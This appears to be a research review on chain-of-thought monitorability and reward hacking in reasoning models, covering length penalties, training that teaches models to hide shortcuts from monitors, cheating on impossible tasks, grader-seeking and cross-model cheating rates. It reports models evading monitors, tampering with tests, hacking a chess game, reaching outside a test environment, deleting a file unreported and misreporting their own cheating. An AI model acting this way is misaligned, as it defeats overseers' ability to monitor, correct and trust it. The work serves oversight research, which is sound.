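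When the smaller model was told to hide the guess, its monitorability score fell from 77.9% at four loops to 41.8% at eight on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The other five sets showed weaker or different trends. Overall, looped models were no less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

This experiment is a poor test of the forecast. The extra loops left accuracy about the same on most tasks, so there is little sign that the models could solve more without writing. Training also hadn't given them a chance to adjust their traces to the extra loops. The declines appeared under instructions to conceal, and differences in trace length didn't fully explain them. The results suggest that extra internal computation can sometimes help a model follow such instructions, which is a different worry from a model writing less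 because it has less need to.

How well a model controls its trace may not have a simple relationship to its monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ran six of OpenAI's evaluations on 12 models and compared the scores with how well each model followed instructions about what to put in its trace. The relationship varied with the type of instruction and the type of evaluation.

### What length penalties do

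Only a few experiments have varied a length penalty and measured its effect on monitorability, and their results are mixed. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier ones. Kaufmann and others predicted a decline and found one, but on toy tasks. MacDermott and others (2025) penalised the number of words and found no consistent effect, although their models learned to reason about reward hacking in Chinese. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple word counter may have counted almost none of that reasoning. If so, the models found a way to keep reasoning with little penalty, and the penalty changed the language of the trace more than its content.

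Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. They used a hard limit on length, a target length stated in the prompt, or a bonus for being shorter than other answers to the same problem. They then tested the models on quite different questions. In one test, the prompt revealed what the user wanted to hear, and in another, a medical question included a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong answer.

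Admissions of pleasing the user remained detectable in shortened traces. Even with some traces up to 70% shorter, no trained model's g-mean² fell more than 0.08 below the original's. The shortest traces still tended to begin with a summary of the user's views. The misleading medical cues were also usually detectable, and most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. The exception was the tightest target, 512 tokens, where all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, with Qwen3-4B's dropping from 0.87 to 0.62.

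This is roughly what one would expect if a mild penalty removes repetition and a severe one also removes short admissions. But the cost-benefit model would have had trouble predicting which admissions would disappear, since both kinds are about a sentence long. One could say afterwards that the user's views were part of the working in the first test and a dispensable remark in the second. To predict this before training with any penalty, an experimenter would have to delete the relevant sentences from the original traces, let the model continue, and measure how often the answer changed.

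The absolute length of a model's traces was a poor predictor of the loss. The Olmo model with the tightest target wrote longer traces than a Qwen model trained with a hard limit, but it scored 0.49 on the medical test, while the Qwen model scored 0.83. The loss depended more on how far training had shortened a model's traces from their original length. This makes sense if models differ in how many words they need to say the same thing, though the correlation (0.68) leaves much of the variation unexplained.

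After training with the tightest target, Qwen3-8B's traces seemed to ignore the cue in 40% of the responses that followed it, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B's traces more often kept the cue but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument, in 37% of such responses, up from 11%. A token count can't detect this second change, because the cue is still in the text and only its stated role has changed.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness, by asking whether a trace helps another model predict how the original model will answer a similar question. Their score is

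(a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no)

where a_cot is the predictor's accuracy with the trace and a_no is its accuracy without it. If the trace raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.3. It fell in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models had become less consistent. The original Olmo model said that every patient with a diabetic glucose level had diabetes, and its trace named glucose as the reason. After training with a 1,000-token target, the traces still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but the model also answered yes in about a quarter of samples for patients with normal glucose. The explanation had stayed much the same while the behaviour became erratic, which a theory of how much to write would not predict.

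In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b, the largest model in these studies, with a length penalty on science questions. Another language model then rated its traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning needed to reach the answer), and combined the two ratings.

| Test | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
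| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate-level science | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The scores fell steadily but stayed high. They also measure something different from g-mean², because a trace can look complete to a judge but omit the hint that determined the answer.

Anwar and colleagues then trained the model that had the length penalty further, rewarding traces that made its output easier to predict. On the science questions, this recovered 56% of the lost score while keeping 80% of the token savings. The length penalty had evidently removed some text that used few tokens and was informative to a reader, because the training did not reward informing a reader. On the AIME, the same training recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings, so making traces more informative can mean giving up more of the token savings.

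### Training on what a trace contains

Training can also put pressure on a trace's content as well as its length. To estimate this effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. The results come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

Over training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

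The 61% fall overstates how many shortcuts became invisible. If the model took 26% more shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned 89 of the first 100 in its trace and would have mentioned about 80 of the 126. Mentioned shortcuts would then have fallen by only about 10%, while unmentioned ones rose from 11 to about 46. A monitor that searched for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the problem got worse.

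A cost-benefit model correctly predicts the direction of the effect. Suppose honest work succeeds 60% of the time, for an average reward of 0.6, while a shortcut always earns 1. If the penalty for discussing the shortcut is 0.5, taking it openly earns 0.5, which is less than honest work. If planning it without writing loses only 0.05, taking it silently earns 0.95, which is more than either. The penalty would push the model towards honest work only if the shortcut were hard to carry out without discussing it. The model should therefore stop writing about simple shortcuts first. If a shortcut needs a long written plan, the model should either keep writing about it or stop taking it. Google's figures don't separate these two kinds of shortcut, so this part is untested.

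One could also have predicted the direction from experience. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Baker and others found in 2025 that penalising talk of reward hacking taught models to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat.

None of this shows that a length penalty would have the same effect. In the worked example, a 20-token admission lowers the reward by 0.0002, the same as any other 20 tokens, so the model gains almost nothing by dropping it. A penalty on the content of the admission can be thousands of times larger. In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the thoughts, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at roughly the same rate. The pressure to stop mentioning shortcuts therefore probably came from training on the text itself rather than from the rest of the reward.

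Longer traces don't undo this kind of damage either. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass the visible tests on programming problems while evading a monitor. After this training, the monitor caught only 1.4% of the model's cheating. Rewarding the model for longer traces raised the detection rate to 3.9%. Training it to write traces that were informative about its output raised the rate to 37.4%, with traces of about the same average length.

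## Forecasting shortcuts on difficult or impossible tasks

An overseer would also want to know when models are likely to cheat. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) use "specification gaming" to mean taking an action that scores highly on the evaluation but that the model's developers or users didn't intend. Reward hacking means much the same thing, though some researchers use that term only for training. In one of their tests, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. The scoring script checks only the format and length of each answer, so a model that invents a summary gets full marks.

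### When a shortcut pays

Suppose the honest route succeeds with probability p_h and takes n_h thousand tokens, while a shortcut passes the check with probability p_s and takes n_s thousand. As before, v is the value of success and c the price of a thousand tokens. Let f be whatever the model loses by cheating, for example because training punished it. The shortcut is then worth taking if

v(p_s − p_h) + c(n_h − n_s) > f

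The first term is the improved chance of success and the second is the saving in tokens.

Suppose a shortcut passes 95% of the time and takes 2,000 tokens, with v = 1, c = 0.01 per thousand tokens and f = 0.2. If honest work succeeds 90% of the time and takes 10,000 tokens, cheating gains 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13, which is less than f, so the model should be honest. If honest work takes 30,000 tokens, the gain rises to 0.33, and the model should cheat. If honest work takes 10,000 tokens but succeeds only 10% of the time, the gain is 0.93. The gain is also 0.93 on an impossible task, where the honest choice is to report the problem at once and score nothing.

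Cheating should therefore become more common as honest work gets longer or less likely to succeed. The chance of success matters more than length with this token penalty, because saving 10,000 tokens is worth only 10 percentage points of accuracy. A model with f = 1 wouldn't cheat in any of these cases.

Persistence could also lead to cheating. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a shortcut in every thousand tokens of work, it has a 10% chance of finding one within 10,000 tokens and a 63% chance within 100,000. Han-yu Wang's comparison of failed attempts suggested that some models might keep going where a person would quit, and those models would find more shortcuts.

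If models cheat to save tokens, they should cheat more at low effort, where the setting discourages long reasoning, but if they cheat because they work long enough to find a way to cheat, they should do so more at high effort.

### Cheating at low and high effort

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing the wrong thing. In one, a sales agent can't reach its quota with valid sales but can log invalid ones. In two others, a programming problem comes with a test that expects a wrong output, so a correct program fails. Every leading model they tested cheated at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 cheated most, and two Claude models cheated least.

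All six models tested at both low and high effort cheated more overall at high effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. If effort made no difference, all six models would change in the same direction only about 3% of the time. But every model cheated less at high effort in at least one setting. With more effort, the Claude models exploited the sales task less often, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often.

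The overall increase in cheating counts against the simple idea that models cheat to save thinking. Both Claude models cheated most, or joint most, with reasoning switched off, which on its own would fit that idea. But if models cheated to save thinking, cheating should have kept falling as they got more room to reason. Instead, it fell at low effort and rose again at high effort. Perhaps some cheating is a first impulse that a little reasoning corrects, while longer reasoning lets models find other ways to cheat.

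Many of the shortcuts also saved no work. Inventing a summary takes more tokens than skipping an empty file, and logging an invalid sale takes an extra step. These shortcuts helped by raising the score above what honest work could reach. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether models cheat to succeed than of whether they cheat to save effort.

A model at high effort may also be better at cheating, for instance because it is more likely to read the scoring script. An experimenter could reduce this problem by describing the shortcut to the model at every effort setting.

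Reinforcement learning had a clearer effect. In four pairs of open models, the version with more reinforcement learning cheated between 32% and 170% more often than the earlier version. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the rest, which makes sense if training consisted largely of coding and mathematics problems. But some of the increase came from greater ability, since the earlier versions often couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat.

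Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling models they could skip an impossible task or end the session sharply reduced cheating by the OpenAI and xAI models, but left it unchanged or slightly higher in the others. On the task with the empty file, this permission brought cheating below 3% in every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7%. Skipping the file earned no points, so a model that only maximised its score would have ignored the permission. Some of the cheating probably occurred because models didn't treat stopping as an option, much as models kept working on questions with a missing premise.

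Misunderstanding can't explain all of the cheating. A direct instruction not to cheat almost eliminated invalid sales but had less effect on the programming problems. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that agents sometimes ignore such instructions even while mentioning them in their reasoning.

### When the honest route gets harder

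*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides the most direct support for the forecast about difficulty. Thaman tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with tools, where the models could cheat by skipping a verification step, working out the answer from nearby files or tampering with the scoring. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that the training released models receive suppresses cheating only while they can still find an honest solution. The formula predicts this pattern when f is moderate.

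Simple changes that closed off opportunities to cheat cut the cheating rate in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before. Opportunity therefore matters as well as difficulty, and longer tasks usually offer more opportunities. If a model has a 1% chance of cheating at each step, it will cheat in about 10% of ten-step tasks even if difficulty has no effect. A fair test of the forecast has to compare cheating rates per opportunity.

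Several experiments used tasks that models couldn't complete honestly. In one, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 hacked the game in 88% of runs and never won normally, while the earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36%. The two models responded very differently to the same hopeless task, but showing that its impossibility caused the cheating would require a comparison with an opponent they could beat.

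*cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* describes an experiment that did vary difficulty, using a simple sorting task and four leading models. When the task was impossible, agents often hacked the tests, even when the prompt explicitly prohibited it, and often admitted that they were being dishonest to avoid failing.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which set rules about how a model may reach a hidden solution. Every model AISI checked tried to break those rules some of the time. On one task that AISI had accidentally made unsolvable, the model kept trying to cheat until its attempts reached outside the test environment and set off a security alert, though they did no damage. The persistence argument predicts this sort of behaviour, but this is a single case.

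AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models become more capable, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. This fits poorly with a forecast based only on difficulty. More capable models should cheat less on the same tasks because they find honest work easier, unless they also get better at finding shortcuts.

When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their traces often contained no reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write before each action, rarely wrote anything before actions that AISI classed as cheating. By contrast, Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes. The tasks and models differed, so a monitor that works well on one set of tests may miss most cheating on another.

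### Does the model serve the grader or the user?

A model can learn to cheat without thinking about its reward. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models training as selection among copies of an agent, where copies that take unrewarded actions disappear. If the scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task, selection favours completing it in every situation, and the agent could come to do so out of habit, even when it should stop.

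Some models seem to respond to what they believe about the grader, the automated process that scores their work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and they measured it by changing the belief while keeping the task the same. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

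The models were saved versions of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise differed about twofold between the early copies and nearly seventyfold between the late ones. Before reading any documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion, so the gap between the late copies came from the other copy learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

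Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the model increasingly chose the style the grader supposedly preferred over styles preferred by users or the company's leadership, or required by a fictional EU law. The documents' effect changed much less when they set the other three against each other, so the model had not just become more willing to follow any document. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

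These results support a stronger claim than *optimal for the training reward*. A habit built up by earlier rewards would not change when the model read that the grader now rewarded something else. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour, so at least some of its choices depended on the reward it expected. This is also part of what *weighing costs during the run* requires, though the experiment didn't involve token costs. The findings apply to coding tasks and to models without safety training, and they may not carry over to OpenAI's released version of o3.

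### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework that explains why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied tasks favour strategies that work everywhere, such as finding out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which more varied tasks can make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start.

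Suppose training has 1,000 batches of problems, and a strategy's weight is multiplied by 1.01 for each batch in which it earns reward. At the start, a trick that works on only one kind of task is 100 times as common as reasoning about the grader. If every batch contains that kind of task, both strategies grow equally and the trick stays 100 times as common. If the batches are split evenly among ten kinds of task, the trick works in 100 batches and its weight grows 2.7-fold. Reasoning about the grader works in all 1,000 and its weight grows about 21,000-fold, so it ends up about 77 times as common as the trick.

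The example assumes a model that learns to reason about the grader on one kind of task will do so on all the others. If that skill transfers poorly, varied training favors it much less. Højmark and colleagues found that grader-following rose during training, but they didn't compare varied training with narrow training, so their results don't test this prediction.

### What other agents get away with

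If a model decides whether to cheat based on its beliefs about the grader, evidence that a shortcut passes should make it cheat more, even if the task stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% did.

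Seeing a cheat also makes it easier to copy, so this result alone doesn't show that acceptance matters. But on a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. Copying one particular solution can't explain that difference.

A strict calculation of payoffs doesn't fit everything Vaid found. Nearly all agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied one labelled as rejected. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses the term "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations, and describes the current form as "still somewhat incoherent". Vaid's agents match that description fairly well.

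### Large differences between models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It runs 20 models through the same 25 scenarios. In one, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and didn't report it. Some of the results are:

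| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, though every model had the same tasks. Ability could explain some of the spread, since the honest route is harder for some models than for others. But it is unlikely to explain most of it on ordinary tasks, especially as AISI found no trend with capability. In the formula, the models probably differ mainly in f, the loss they attach to cheating, and in what they expect the grader to accept. Nobody can infer either from task length or token price.

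Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

### Forecasts an overseer could use now

An overseer can expect more cheating when a model has no honest way to succeed. To check this for a particular model, an evaluator could make solvable and unsolvable versions of the same tasks, assign runs to them at random, and give half the runs in each group permission to stop. Distinguishing a cheating rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 runs per group. Meanwhile, it makes sense to confirm that a task is solvable before giving it to an agent, and to tell the agent plainly what to do if it gets stuck.

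Long runs should also contain more cheating than short ones. If the rate per thousand tokens stays constant, the extra cheating comes from having more opportunities. If the rate rises as honest attempts fail, the model is probably responding to its falling chance of success. A rising rate would justify closer monitoring late in a run, or a limit on how long an agent can keep failing.

The evidence only weakly supports predicting that a model will cheat slightly more at high effort settings, and there are exceptions on individual tasks. Neither lowering nor raising the effort setting is therefore a dependable safeguard. Evaluators should test a new model at every setting its users can choose, including no reasoning.

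Developers can make a more precise forecast because they can see the model before reinforcement learning and know the reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the change in a behaviour's log-weight per batch as

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is its average advantage under the reward, and κη is a constant for the training method. Training reinforces a shortcut that appears in 10% of attempts ten times as strongly as one that appears in 1% and has the same average advantage. Beam's developers found that combining prevalence with reward advantage predicted changes better than prevalence alone. They compared predicted and actual reward gains across 318 training runs, but those gains measured how well models followed various principles, not how often they cheated.

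To apply the method to cheating, a developer would count each type of shortcut before training, predict its rate after training, and then compare the prediction with the actual rate. The count should include traits that aren't part of the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in a small simulation that such a trait spreads if it tends to occur in successful attempts, but can't spread if it occurs in no attempts. A shortcut missing from the first sample could still emerge later, so one count before training isn't enough. Repeating Højmark and colleagues' test at several stages would show whether the model was also becoming more sensitive to its grader.

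All of these checks depend on detecting the cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model judge was very good at spotting clear cases in programming tasks, and that extra hidden tests added little. In its review of agent evaluations, the US standards agency NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating and warned that its search tool could have missed some. An evaluator could estimate the number of missed cases by having people read a random sample of the runs the judge cleared.
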